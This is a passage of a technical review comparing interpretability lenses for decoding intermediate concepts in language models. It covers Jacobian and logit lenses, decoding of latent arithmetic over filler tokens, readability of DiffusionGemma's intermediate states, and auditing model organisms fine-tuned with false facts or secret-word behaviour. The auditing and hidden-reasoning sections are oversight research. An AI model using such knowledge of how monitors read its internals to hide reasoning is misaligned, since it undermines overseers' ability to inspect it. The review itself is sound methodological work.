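|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering intermediate concepts | best | second | worst |
| Agreeing with the next-token distribution, in most layers | worst | second | best |

The tuned lens agreed best with the model's output at every depth, partly because of the learned bias discussed earlier. The Jacobian lens had a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a defect", because their lens isn't trained to anticipate the output.

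Their conclusion depends on the concept scores, because disagreement alone doesn't support it. A lens that printed random tokens would also have a high KL divergence. The comparison shows that someone who picked a lens for Sonnet 4.5 by next-token agreement would pick the least useful of the three for finding intermediate concepts.

*The Jacobian lens* provides a partial check with a different model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. It runs the six released prompt sets using a Jacobian lens fitted on 100 Wikipedia texts and takes the best rank over layers 1 to 23. It doesn't include a tuned lens.

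| Set | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The Jacobian lens again scores highest on all six tests, though the pattern differs from Sonnet's. Its lead on multihop prompts is among the larger ones, while on poetry the two lenses are nearly tied, with scores close to zero. A model this small may not plan rhymes at all, in which case there is nothing for either lens to find. A low score alone doesn't show whether the lens failed to recover the concept or the model never computed it.

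Most of the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from the middle layers. At layer 17, it ranked about 60 percent of the concepts higher than the logit lens did, compared with about 16 percent in the early layers.

The Jacobian lens's poor agreement with the output, the other half of the reversal, depends more on the model. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation, measures how often each lens's top token matches the model's own. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matches at least as often as the Jacobian lens. But at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens matches 10.7 percent of the time and the logit lens 2.7 percent. In layers 19 to 26 of Gemma-2-9B, the Jacobian lens matches 11 to 14 percent of the time and the logit lens 6 to 8 percent, though the logit lens overtakes it in later layers.

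These results don't strictly contradict the ones from Sonnet 4.5, because a lens can have the right top token more often and still have a higher KL divergence if it assigns very high probability to the wrong token when it errs. But they show that it isn't safe to assume the Jacobian lens always agrees least with the next token. The two measures rank the lenses differently on Sonnet, but they need not do so on every model.

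### Deleting and swapping concepts

A readout of "Mars" could reflect something the model computes but doesn't use. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also compared the lenses on two tests of causal relevance, using the direction each lens assigns to the intermediate concept.

In the ablation test, they removed the hidden state's component along that direction. If v is the direction scaled to length 1, the new state is

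h − (h · v) v

They then ran the rest of the model and measured the KL divergence between its new and original outputs. A large divergence is good because it means the output depended on the direction. On multihop prompts, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as deleting the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction for the same word.

Deleting a direction shows that it matters to the output, but not what it represents. Removing a large part of the state can disturb the model regardless of what that part represents, so deleting random directions of the same size is a useful control. In a broader experiment on Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active Jacobian-lens directions at each position. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to near zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions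 were almost unaffected.

*JLence* did not reproduce that selectivity in models of up to 9 billion parameters. In an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, removing a fixed set of 40 directions derived from the lens reduced multi-step reasoning performance by 35.6 percent, while removing 40 random directions reduced it by 31.8 percent. Anthropic's procedure chose new directions at every position, but other *JLence* tests that chose them for each input gave no better results. *JLence* attributes the lack of selectivity to smaller models using these directions for everything. The difference in method is an equally good explanation until someone runs the same procedure on models of several sizes.

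Swapping concepts tests a more specific prediction. In the opening example, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs from 8 to 6. To make this swap, Gurnee and colleagues express part of the hidden state as an amount of the "spider" direction plus an amount of the "ant" direction. They then exchange the two amounts, for example changing 3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 3, and leave the rest of the state alone. The calculation accounts for overlap between the two directions so that it doesn't count a shared part twice.

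A successful swap is better evidence than a successful deletion, because general damage to the model would rarely produce the one answer that fits the new concept. On 50 two-step factual prompts, swapping in a random concept from the same category changed the answer as predicted 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In all three models, swaps succeeded more often with the Jacobian lens's directions than with those of the other two lenses.

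The "spider" direction might partly encode "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly and skip the reasoning. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers' own directions, and tried each swap at different layers. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers, which is hard to explain if both swaps worked by changing the answer directly.

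They also checked whether the lens captures the part of the state that the model uses. To represent each concept without relying on the lens, they averaged the hidden states from several prompts that imply the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into a combination of 25 Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, yet swapping it alone changed the answer as predicted on 61 percent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they held the lens directions for the concept at their original values in all later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 percent. So the lens captures only a small part of what the model stores about a concept, but that part has most of the effect on the answer.

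This doesn't hold equally for every kind of concept. Another experiment swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 types of question, such as a country's capital or language. The predicted answer appeared in 76 of 192 swaps, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or its representation of "four" may not line up with the lens's direction for the word. In either case, one can't assume that a number in a readout has the same influence on the answer as a country.

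A swap can also succeed because the direction is too broad. *JLence* swapped France for China and got the expected changes in capital, language, continent and currency on several open models. As a control, it applied the same swap to a question about Germany, where nothing should change. On Qwen2.5-7B, the answer stayed "Berlin". On Gemma-2-9B, "Berlin" had a probability of 58 percent before the swap, but the swap raised "Beijing" to 72 percent. In that model, the direction labeled "France" behaves more like one for European countries in general, which the test on the French prompt alone would not have revealed.

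### What the benchmark leaves out

Anthropic both invented the lens and wrote the prompts. Gurnee and colleagues also compared several versions of the lens on the same six sets, so they may have tuned it to the test. Any effect of tuning is probably small, because the versions all performed similarly and a Jacobian lens fitted on only 10 sequences already beat the other two lenses. The result on Qwen also suggests that the advantage isn't limited to the models Anthropic had in mind, but it uses the same prompts, so we can't tell from it whether those prompts are representative.

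The choice of concepts is a bigger problem. A researcher who wants single-token intermediates naturally thinks of things with short, familiar names, such as planets, animals, small numbers and rhyme words. The Jacobian lens finds directions that dispose the model to say particular tokens, so it has the best chance of showing these concepts. Concepts that take several tokens are excluded.

An experiment in the same paper shows what the benchmark can miss. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage with lines of roughly equal width and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length in some form, but no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens's readouts. When they asked for the line length, the model answered 46 and number tokens appeared at 20 positions in the prompt. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer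 to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

Line length meets most of the benchmark's conditions because the model needs it and neither the prompt nor the output states it. If the benchmark had included line-breaking prompts, the Jacobian lens would have scored close to zero on them. The high scores therefore apply to computations whose steps the model represents in words, and nobody knows what share of a model's computations that is.

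The model might also not take the expected step. *JLence* uses a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. The intended route goes from the tower to France to Paris, so the target should be "France". But a model trained on many texts about the Eiffel Tower in Paris could answer without identifying the country.

The readouts are inconclusive. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, "France" ranks first at layer 6 and "Paris" is among the top few tokens from layer 7, which fits the intended route. On Gemma-2-9B, "Paris" reaches the top at layer 25, with "France" just below it. *JLence* presents the early appearance of "Paris" as a success for the Jacobian lens, since the logit lens doesn't rank it first until layer 31. But Anthropic's benchmark gives no credit for "Paris", because it is the answer. Gurnee and colleagues treat showing the answer early as a fault of the tuned lens.

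Swaps can help show whether the model used the intermediate concept. If replacing France with Italy changes the answer to Rome, the model is probably using the country. If the answer stays the same, the model may have gone straight from the tower to Paris, or the lens's direction may match the model's representation of France poorly. The 30 percent of swaps that failed on Sonnet 4.5 could include both cases. One could therefore score recovery only on prompts where swapping an independently derived representation, such as the averaged hidden states from the 90-prompt experiment, changes the answer. Lenses would then not be penalized for failing to show a step that the model skipped.

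### A replication on GPT-2

A self-described beginner working on an Intel Mac independently tried to replicate the lens on GPT-2 and concluded that it doesn't work there. The experimenter fitted Jacobian lenses to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million) and compared them with the logit lens.

The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's top next token on 60 prompts not used in fitting. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. Its median rank for the token was between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's was in the thousands in the early layers and reached 5 to 38 only in the last two. In GPT-2 medium, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers. At the remaining layer, the ranks were practically equal, 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens, though the experimenter counts it as a win for the Jacobian lens.

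This test measures next-token agreement, on which Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens does worst. Their account predicts that it would lose to the logit lens here, so the result supports their description of the lens more than it counts against it. The gap is still strikingly large, even given that the logit lens works comparatively well on GPT-2 and so leaves less for the Jacobian lens to correct.

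The experimenter also tested how much probability each lens gave to the tokens at the next five positions. This is a fairer test because the Jacobian lens averages effects on later positions as well as the current one. The Jacobian lens did not catch up with the logit lens further ahead, though one might expect it to if it shows what the model is going to say. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, it was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from about 5 nats at the nearest position to about 7 at the furthest.

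Gurnee and colleagues' account doesn't predict this result, but it doesn't clearly rule it out. The lens averages over many texts to find what a state generally disposes the model to say. That need not match the next tokens in a particular passage, many of which are commas and words like "the". In their tests, Gurnee and colleagues looked for a concept, such as a planned rhyme, and ignored the rest of the upcoming text.

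The size of the gap also suggests that something other than content is involved. A lens that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would score −10.8 nats on every token. If the Jacobian lens did at least that well, the logit lens, which scored 8 nats higher, would have to average −2.8 nats or better. That would mean giving the correct token a probability of at least about 6 percent (as a geometric mean) up to five positions ahead, which is unlikely for a middle layer of GPT-2 small. More likely, the Jacobian lens scored worse than a uniform guess, which can happen only if its readouts put far too much probability on a few wrong tokens. It could still rank the right words reasonably high, so comparing ranks at the later positions would be more informative.

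The first lenses used only 30 text sequences, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, but refitting on 150 made little difference. Skipping the first 32 tokens of each sequence helped much more. It improved the Jacobian lens's average median rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still far behind the logit lens. This sensitivity is a reason to be cautious about any single implementation, even though this one passed a numerical check of its derivatives.

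Following up a reader's suggestion that word frequency explains part of the Jacobian lens's output, the experimenter found that a constant term shared by both lenses had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing this term made both lenses much worse. At the first layer, the logit lens's median rank went from 43 to 910 and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The logit lens still did better, but much of its apparent success at that layer had come from favoring common tokens.

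In another variation, the experimenter kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in the Jacobian matrix. The Jacobian lens then beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens appeared at the top of its readouts across the 60 prompts, and they were generic filler such as commas and spaces. This version of the lens is close to the constant lens described earlier, and it beat the logit lens for the same reason.

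None of these experiments looked for an intermediate concept, so they don't test the claim that the Jacobian lens recovers such concepts better than the logit lens. The six released prompt sets would test that claim directly on GPT-2 if the scorer kept only the prompts that GPT-2 answers correctly. Few of the two-step questions might remain, because GPT-2 is a small model.

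## Near misses in silent arithmetic and in text diffusion

The Jacobian lens tests check for one exact token per prompt. If that token is "43", a readout of "42" counts as a miss, just as a meaningless word fragment would, even though 42 might be an earlier step in the same calculation. Two studies from 2026 sorted decoded tokens by how they relate to the target. In the first, most misses were other numbers from the same problem. In the second, the share of meaningful tokens depended on how far down the list of decoded tokens the researchers looked.

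### Arithmetic behind a row of dots

Some large models answer more accurately when meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, separates the question from the answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tried to decode what the models compute over the filler. They asked DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and had it reply with just a number. Mozart died at 35, so the intermediate concept is 35 and the answer is 128. Accuracy on these one-fact additions rose from 54 percent without filler to about 72 percent with 100 or more filler items.

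To find it, they apply the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the model's layers. Some tokens rank high whatever the question, so they subtract each token's average probability over all questions at the same layer and position. They then add up what remains:

score(t) = sum over layers and positions of (q(t) − average q(t))

Here q is the readout, and only the top 30 tokens at each layer and position are included. Each token's total sums over layers and positions, so a number that appears weakly in many places can outrank one that appears strongly in a single place. An LLM judge, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the 50 tokens with the highest totals and names the most likely number and up to ten alternatives.

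The table shows how often the target came first, in the top two or in the top ten, over 3,239 correct answers with nine versions of the filler. In the row without a judge, ranks count only the numbers in the list, not words or punctuation.

| | First | Top two | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 63.4% | 84.8% | 96.8% |
| Haiku | 74.2% | 89.3% | 97.6% |
| Sonnet | 83.7% | 94.3% | 99.2% |

The choice of lens made little difference. On a similar task, a Jacobian lens found the hidden values at the same layers and positions as the logit lens, and their accuracies differed by at most two percentage points. Those layers were all late, whereas the Jacobian lens's advantage on Qwen came mostly from the middle layers.

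### Which wrong numbers?

When 35 is missing from the top two, the top number is usually 93, the number given in the question. Across the filler versions, the top number was the given number in 39 to 69 percent of such failures and the final answer in 16 to 29 percent. It was off by one, as in "42" for "43", in only a few percent, so a near miss was much more often a different quantity from the same sum.

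Another task shows this more clearly because it has more steps. The prompt defines variables with nonsense names and asks for a value that depends on one of them. In one example, the model has to go from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, and the target is 79, the value of the variable in the question. Brauer and colleagues report which number came first in 1,824 correctly answered examples. Converted to shares of all examples, their figures are:

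| Top number | In the example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 79 | 55% |
| Next step | 158 | 30% |
| Final answer | 129 | 6% |
| Previous step | 100 | 3% |
| Another number from the problem | | 3% |
| A number unrelated to the problem | | 2% |

An exact-match score would be 55 percent and would count the other 45 percent as equally wrong, although only about 2 percent of the top numbers were unrelated to the problem.

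Exact matching can make failed calculations look better decoded than successful ones. In two-fact addition, the model adds the atomic numbers of two elements. With ten dots of filler, both atomic numbers were among DeepSeek's top two in 34 percent of the examples it answered correctly and 55 percent of those it got wrong. The sum itself took one of the top two places in 22 percent of correct examples and 2 percent of wrong ones, leaving room for at most one atomic number. A scorer who also recorded the sum would see that, in the wrong examples, the model had usually retrieved both numbers but failed to add them.

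The model also uses what the decoded positions hold when it answers. For 405 pairs of questions that differed only in the first element, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored attention data at filler positions from the first question into the second. Copying all 53 positions moved the first question's answer up 70 ranks in the second question's predictions. Copying only the 12 positions where the first atomic number was often decodable moved it up 65 ranks, and copying the other 41 moved it up 12. As with the Eiffel Tower transplant, the direction responsible for the effect is unknown.

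### Does the judge read the number or work it out?

Sonnet's higher score could mean it picks the right number from a messy list, or that it works it out from other clues. The judge saw the 50 tokens with their scores, and instructions saying the tokens were hints about the number the model was thinking about during a calculation. It did not see the question or the model's answer.

In one control, Sonnet received the list from a different question. Its top-two accuracy on one-fact addition with ten dots fell from 92.9 to 1.1 percent, so it wasn't guessing from the instructions alone. But swapping the lists removes both the number and any clues to it, so this control doesn't show whether Sonnet read the number in the original list or inferred it from clues.

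The clues can be strong enough to identify the numbers being added. In a list that Brauer and colleagues print for two-fact addition, the first token is 硼, Chinese for boron. "Neptune" and "93" come soon after, followed by "5", "Np" and "Californ". Boron has atomic number 5 and neptunium (Np) has 93, which add up to 98, the atomic number of californium. A judge that knows the periodic table could name 5 and 93 even if neither number were in the list.

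Two more controls tested this on two-fact addition, using Sonnet with DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, another large open model. Each score is how often both atomic numbers were in the top two.

| What Sonnet sees | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Numbers only | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| Full list, with the two targets replaced by random numbers | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| No judge | 35.2% | 74.1% |

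When Sonnet was given only numbers, it did about as well as using no judge. So it gains little from arithmetic, such as looking for two numbers that add up to a third, and needs the words. On the variable task, where the names are nonsense, both judges scored 82.6 percent and direct matching scored 82.1 percent.

Brauer and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude from the drop in the third row that Sonnet selects numbers from the list and doesn't generate them. After both targets had been replaced, Sonnet still named them 39.2 percent of the time on DeepSeek, more often than direct matching found them in the original list. A few targets may have survived as words, since the printed list also includes 五号 ("number five"). Sonnet probably worked out most of the rest from element names. It may be able to do this more often than the figure suggests, because the random replacements were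 misleading clues.

This kind of inference can inflate the score because the element names are in the question. If a hidden state merely repeated "boron" and "neptunium", Sonnet, the judge, could supply the atomic numbers 5 and 93 from memory, and the model would get credit for recalling them.

Nobody ran these two controls on one-fact addition, so we don't know how much of the rise from 84.8 to 94.3 percent comes from Sonnet recalling facts such as Mozart's age at death. Better selection could explain the whole rise, since the target is among the top ten numbers 96.8 percent of the time. For now, 84.8 percent is the safer measure of what the readouts contain. The higher figure is still useful to someone auditing a model, who wants the right answer even if the judge reached it partly through its own reasoning.

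### Sorting the guesses of a text diffusion model

Most language models write one token at a time. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, works at once on a block of 256 tokens called a canvas. The canvas starts as random tokens, and the model revises it in up to 48 steps. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the model can change any token in the current canvas at any step.

Between steps, the model also passes along a vector for each position, which is the average of all the token embeddings weighted by the probabilities the model has just predicted. These intermediate states come between complete runs through the model's layers, so the ranked list for each one is the model's own prediction at that step.

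Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, asked whether a short list of tokens could stand in for each vector. They found two ways to shorten the list without lowering the model's benchmark scores. One keeps the eight most probable tokens, and the other keeps every token with a probability above 0.03. (The caption of one chart gives 0.3, but the text and the experiment use 0.03.) They then generated responses to 800 user prompts and put each remaining token in the first category that fit:

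| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| Final token | Matches the token that ends up at this position |
| Adjacent token | Matches a final token up to ten positions away |
| Similar to final | One of the 50 nearest neighbors of this position's final token |
| Similar to adjacent | One of the 50 nearest neighbors of a nearby final token |
| Other | Fits none of these, and counts as uninterpretable |

A program assigned the categories, so there was no judge that could work out an answer itself. "Nearest" means the highest cosine similarity in the embedding matrix of Gemma 4 31B, a related model. Such neighbors may share a script or spelling instead of a meaning, as with the Vocabulary Cluster Score.

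With the 0.03 cut-off, more than 85 percent of the tokens fit one of the first four categories, even at the earliest steps. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, a summary by the same team, gives the remaining share as about 10 percent. When the researchers kept the top eight instead of using the cut-off, many tokens fell into "other", especially at later steps.

If the intermediate states are not assumed to be readable, the longest chain of computation between readable states is 28.6 times as long as in the ordinary Gemma model. If they are assumed to be readable, it is only 1.1 times as long.

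### Why the cut-off changes the verdict

Suppose that late in the process the model gives "river", which is also the final token, a probability of 0.99 at some position, and gives the next seven tokens about 0.001 each. The 0.03 cut-off keeps only "river", so 100 percent of the kept tokens are interpretable. The top-eight rule keeps all eight, so if the other seven fit no category, only 12.5 percent are interpretable, even though the state is the same. Weighting each token by its probability would give about 99 percent under either rule.

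Engels and colleagues think the lower-ranked tokens are probably noise, but can't rule out that these tokens carry hidden reasoning. The follow-up post *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning?* mostly supports the noise explanation. With more steps and a gentler sampling procedure, DiffusionGemma kept most of its accuracy even when only the top token was passed along.

The post also reports exceptions. When asked to pick a letter and then write the one three places later, the model would normally write G and J. When the researchers gave H more probability at an intermediate step but kept G the most likely, the second letter changed from J to K. In another example, the phrase "All for one and one for all" started with almost no probability and gradually displaced the leading candidate. Deleting its tokens partway through prevented this. A cut-off of 0.03 would probably have hidden the phrase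 at first.

The cut-off also affects early and late steps differently. Before calculating the probabilities, DiffusionGemma divides its scores by a temperature that falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which increasingly favors the top token. If two tokens would have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent without this adjustment, the second gets 6 percent at the start and 0.4 percent at the end. The same prediction therefore adds two tokens to the count early on and one later. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 40 tokens, none passes the cut-off and the position isn't counted. The 85 percent figure therefore covers only tokens in which the model already had some confidence.

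Common words also raise the share counted as interpretable. "The" has a frequency of 4 to 5 percent in Wikipedia, so if positions were independent, it would appear in a window of 21 positions about 60 percent of the time. A readout that always produced "the" would therefore count as interpretable more often than not. Scoring the same tokens against the final text of an unrelated response would measure this effect, but Engels and colleagues report no such control.

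All four interpretable categories use the final text as their target, so they measure loose agreement with the output and can misclassify intermediate steps. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" for any 3 in the units place. It often wrote "3" first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it. The rules could put this useful digit in "other" if no other 3 remained nearby, and would count it as interpretable for the wrong reason if one did. The team acknowledges in its summary that some tokens in "other" may be meaningful intermediates.

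### A graded score

The two studies suggest a score that gives partial credit. For the variable task with target 79, it might look like this, with invented weights:

| Relation to target | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 79 | 1.0 |
| Same meaning | "seventy-nine" | 0.9 |
| Same computation | 158 | 0.5 |
| Same type | 42 | 0.2 |
| Unrelated | "euw" | 0 |

A readout of "158", "129" and "42" scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3, or 0.40. A readout of "79", "euw" and "loc" scores 0.33. With exact matching, the first readout would score 0.

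One objection is that the weights are arbitrary. Lowering the weight for "same computation" to 0.3 reduces the first score to 0.27 and reverses the order. The same problem affects real data. In the variable task, 55 percent of top numbers were exact and 39 percent were other steps in the calculation, so those two groups alone could contribute between 0.55 and 0.94 to the score, depending on the weight given to the other steps.

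Reporting the share in each category avoids choosing weights. It can also show when the choice doesn't matter. Let C_1 be the share of exact tokens, C_2 the share that are exact or have the same meaning, and so on down to C_4, which leaves out only unrelated tokens. With weights w_1 to w_4, and zero for unrelated tokens, the score is

(w_1 − w_2) C_1 + (w_2 − w_3) C_2 + (w_3 − w_4) C_3 + w_4 C_4

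As long as better categories get at least as much credit as worse ones, none of the differences is negative, so a lens whose share is at least as high as another's at all four levels can't score lower, whatever the weights. Neither of the two readouts above meets this condition. The second leads on exact tokens (33 percent to 0), but the first leads once other steps count (67 percent to 33), so which one is better depends on what the scorer wants to know.

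People can also disagree about how to rank the categories. In the Mozart question, 93 is part of the computation, but it arguably deserves no credit because it is in the prompt and reveals nothing hidden. Numbers close to the right answer are hard to rank too. When DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, it first wrote 9 and later corrected it to 8. A scorer who treats 9 as nearly right would miss that the model changed its answer.

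A control matters more when the category is broader. Brauer and colleagues note that a Jacobian lens on DeepSeek V3 raises all number tokens together through the first two-thirds of the network, which would count as a "same type" match on any arithmetic question. Looser matching also makes chance hits more likely. For two-fact addition, they put the chance of finding the sum, or a number within one of either target, at 11 percent. That is about the chance with two random numbers from 1 to 100, and with ten it would be about half. A fair control therefore uses the same categories and list length.

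## Fine-tuning topics: the share of tokens a judge calls relevant

No complete list exists of the tokens that fit a topic such as cake baking, so researchers ask an LLM judge which decoded tokens are relevant. A question like Mozart's age at death plus 93 doesn't need a judge, because anyone can list the numbers a good readout might contain. Three recent studies used a judge with fine-tuned models, which are finished models trained further on a smaller set of texts. Because the researchers choose those texts, they know the right topic and can check whether it appears in tokens decoded while the model processes unrelated text.

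### Decoding a difference

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied 33 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known peculiarity. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six were trained on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and six gave hints about a word they were supposed to keep secret. The last was trained only on number sequences and picked up a preference for cats from them.

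The method runs the original model and its fine-tuned copy on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At the middle layer, it subtracts the original's hidden state from the copy's at each of the first five token positions, then averages over the samples:

d_j = average of (h_finetuned,j − h_base,j)

Effects that depend on the particular text mostly average out. If fine-tuning has made the model slightly more likely to write about cake regardless of the input, that tendency remains in d_j.

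Minder and colleagues decode these five vectors with the logit lens, which treats d_j as if it were a hidden state, and with Patchscope, which uses the model itself as the decoder. For Patchscope, they write a prompt that repeats words on either side of an arrow, such as "river → river" and "chair → chair", and ends with a question mark. They insert λd_j, the difference multiplied by a number λ, into the hidden state at the question mark, then run the remaining layers as usual and take the next-token distribution as the readout. The repeated words make the model likely to name whatever the last position represents, so a vector that represents cake should produce "cake". They combine the readouts from several prompts to make the result less dependent on any one of them.

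### Twenty tokens and five positions

The token-relevance score uses the top 20 tokens of each readout. GPT-5 mini, the judge, receives a description of the fine-tuning objective and the 100 most frequent tokens in the fine-tuning data, with common English words left out. It marks each decoded token as relevant or irrelevant, and the score is

relevance = (relevant tokens) / 20

Each model gets the score of its best position. With Patchscope, the judge called between 20 and 80 percent of the tokens relevant, depending on the model and the kind of fine-tuning. The logit lens scored lower.

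For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks" and "investments", but also "these", "high" and "should". For a cake model, they included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "you", "art" and "science". Some of these are easy to judge, but others, like "high" and "masterful", could fit many topics.

As baselines, Minder and colleagues scored the average hidden states of the original model and of the fine-tuned model, without subtracting one from the other. The original model's score is the share of tokens that seem to fit the topic without the fine-tuning. Picking the best of several scores raises the result by chance, as with the best-layer rule in the Jacobian lens tests. The baselines account for this because they also take the best of five positions. If each token had a 5 percent chance of fitting the topic by accident, the best of five independent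 lists of 20 tokens would average about 11 percent.

They also tested whether the fine-tuned model uses the difference. While the model read its own fine-tuning data, they replaced the hidden state's component along d_j with the original model's component. Predictions got worse in all three models tested. On ordinary text, the same replacement improved predictions in two models. In the third, it made them slightly worse, about as much as replacing control directions did. The likely explanation is overfitting, since a model whose training documents are all about cake can lower its loss by always favoring cake-related tokens. These results are good evidence that the vector as a whole affects the output, but the experiment didn't test the direction for "cake" or any other single token.

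### The choice of λ

Patchscope needs a value for λ. If λ is too small, the vector may have little effect on the prediction, and if λ is too large, the vector may disrupt the model. Minder and colleagues have an LLM choose the best value. The LLM has to base its choice on the tokens each value produces, and a list with a recognizable theme looks better than a jumble. The procedure therefore selects partly for plausible tokens before the judge measures how plausible they are.

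The logit lens has no λ to choose, because it normalizes the vector before multiplying by the unembedding matrix, so doubling d_j leaves the readout practically unchanged. Some of Patchscope's lead over the logit lens could therefore come from the search for λ.

The search doesn't necessarily make the score wrong. If d_j contains information about cake, choosing a suitable λ just makes that information legible. An LLM that isn't told the topic can favor coherent lists, but not lists about cake in particular. The search should inflate the score only slightly for a narrow topic like cats, and more for a broad one like medicine, which a coherent list could match by luck.

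To measure the inflation, one would run the same search on vectors that contain nothing about the topic. Minder and colleagues already made suitable vectors as controls for their replacement test, by subtracting the original model's activations at two random positions in chat text. Scoring these against the cake description, with λ chosen by the LLM and with λ fixed in advance, might give results like these (the numbers are invented):

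| | λ fixed in advance | λ chosen by an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the cake model | 40% | 55% |
| Control vector | 5% | 15% |

The search raises the cake model's score by 15 points, but it also raises the score of an unrelated vector by 10, so the margin over the control rises only from 35 to 40 points. If each baseline in the original study had its own search for λ, the baselines already include some of this effect. However, average hidden states differ from difference vectors in many other ways.

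### An agent with and without the tokens

A list of mostly relevant tokens may still reveal little about the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues therefore gave their results to an auditing agent, GPT-5 with instructions to work out what the fine-tuning was for. The agent received the decoded tokens and could send up to five prompts to both models. A grader then scored the accuracy of its description from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a 2 required the right topic and higher scores required specific facts.

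The agent scored at least 2 for 91 percent of the models and at least 4 for 30 percent. Without the decoding results, but with 50 prompts instead of five, it reached those scores for 39 and 1 percent. But besides the tokens, the agent also saw answers that the model wrote while the researchers steered it with d_j. One such answer, to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, included "a cozy cat coffee". The agent's success therefore can't validate the token lists by themselves.

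*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. Its method compares the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give each possible next token on ordinary text, records which tokens fine-tuning raised most in each context, and lists the tokens that come up most often. This doesn't involve decoding a middle layer, but the judging is similar. The researchers remove stopwords (very common words such as "the"), have GPT-5 mini classify the list in three shuffled orders, and average the shares of relevant tokens.

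They then ran the GPT-5 agent with and without the list, letting it question both models each time. They repeated the test on models whose fine-tuning data included varying amounts of unrelated text, from none to twice as much as the data on the topic. At every mixture, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the method of Minder and colleagues, and the agent earned higher grades.

So on these models, the method that scored higher on relevance also gave the agent more useful information. This supports using the relevance score to choose between methods. It lends less support to the judge's decisions about individual tokens, because the agent saw the whole list and may have needed only a few entries. Kocher and colleagues point out that even a small percentage of relevant tokens can be enough to identify the topic. Three specific words could help the agent more than fifteen vague ones,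 although the vague list would score five times as high.

Tokens that a judge would reject can also be informative. One model had learned false facts about cakes and comments in Python code. When Kocher and colleagues grouped the tokens that rose in the same contexts, one group was almost entirely fragments in capitals, such as "ATERIAL" and "ENTION", which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. Another group contained "guard", which the documents use in invented names like "CodeGuard". These tokens aren't about baking or code comments, but an auditor could learn from them what the training documents looked like.

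To test the judge's decisions, one could give one agent only the tokens marked relevant, another only the rejected tokens, and a third a list from an unrelated model. If the rejected tokens helped as much as the relevant ones, the judge would be missing a lot of information. The third agent's success rate would show how often an agent succeeds through its own questions when its clues are useless.

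### The same quirk, trained seven ways

A lens may find no relevant tokens either because it failed to read the hidden state or because fine-tuning left no relevant information there. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by training each quirk into small models in different ways. One family of models learned eight false facts about cakes, another learned to favor Italian food, and a third learned to mention submarines whenever the subject was military.

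Each quirk had seven versions. The researchers made six of them by training the model further after its normal training, using synthetic documents, sample conversations, or preference pairs, which show the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. They used each kind of data both alone and mixed half and half with unrelated data. For the seventh version, they built the quirk into the model's original preference training, where it affected less than 2.5 percent of the pairs. They adjusted the amount of training so that every version of a quirk showed it about equally often. For example, the five submarine models in the main results mentioned submarines in 75 to 81 percent of answers to military questions.

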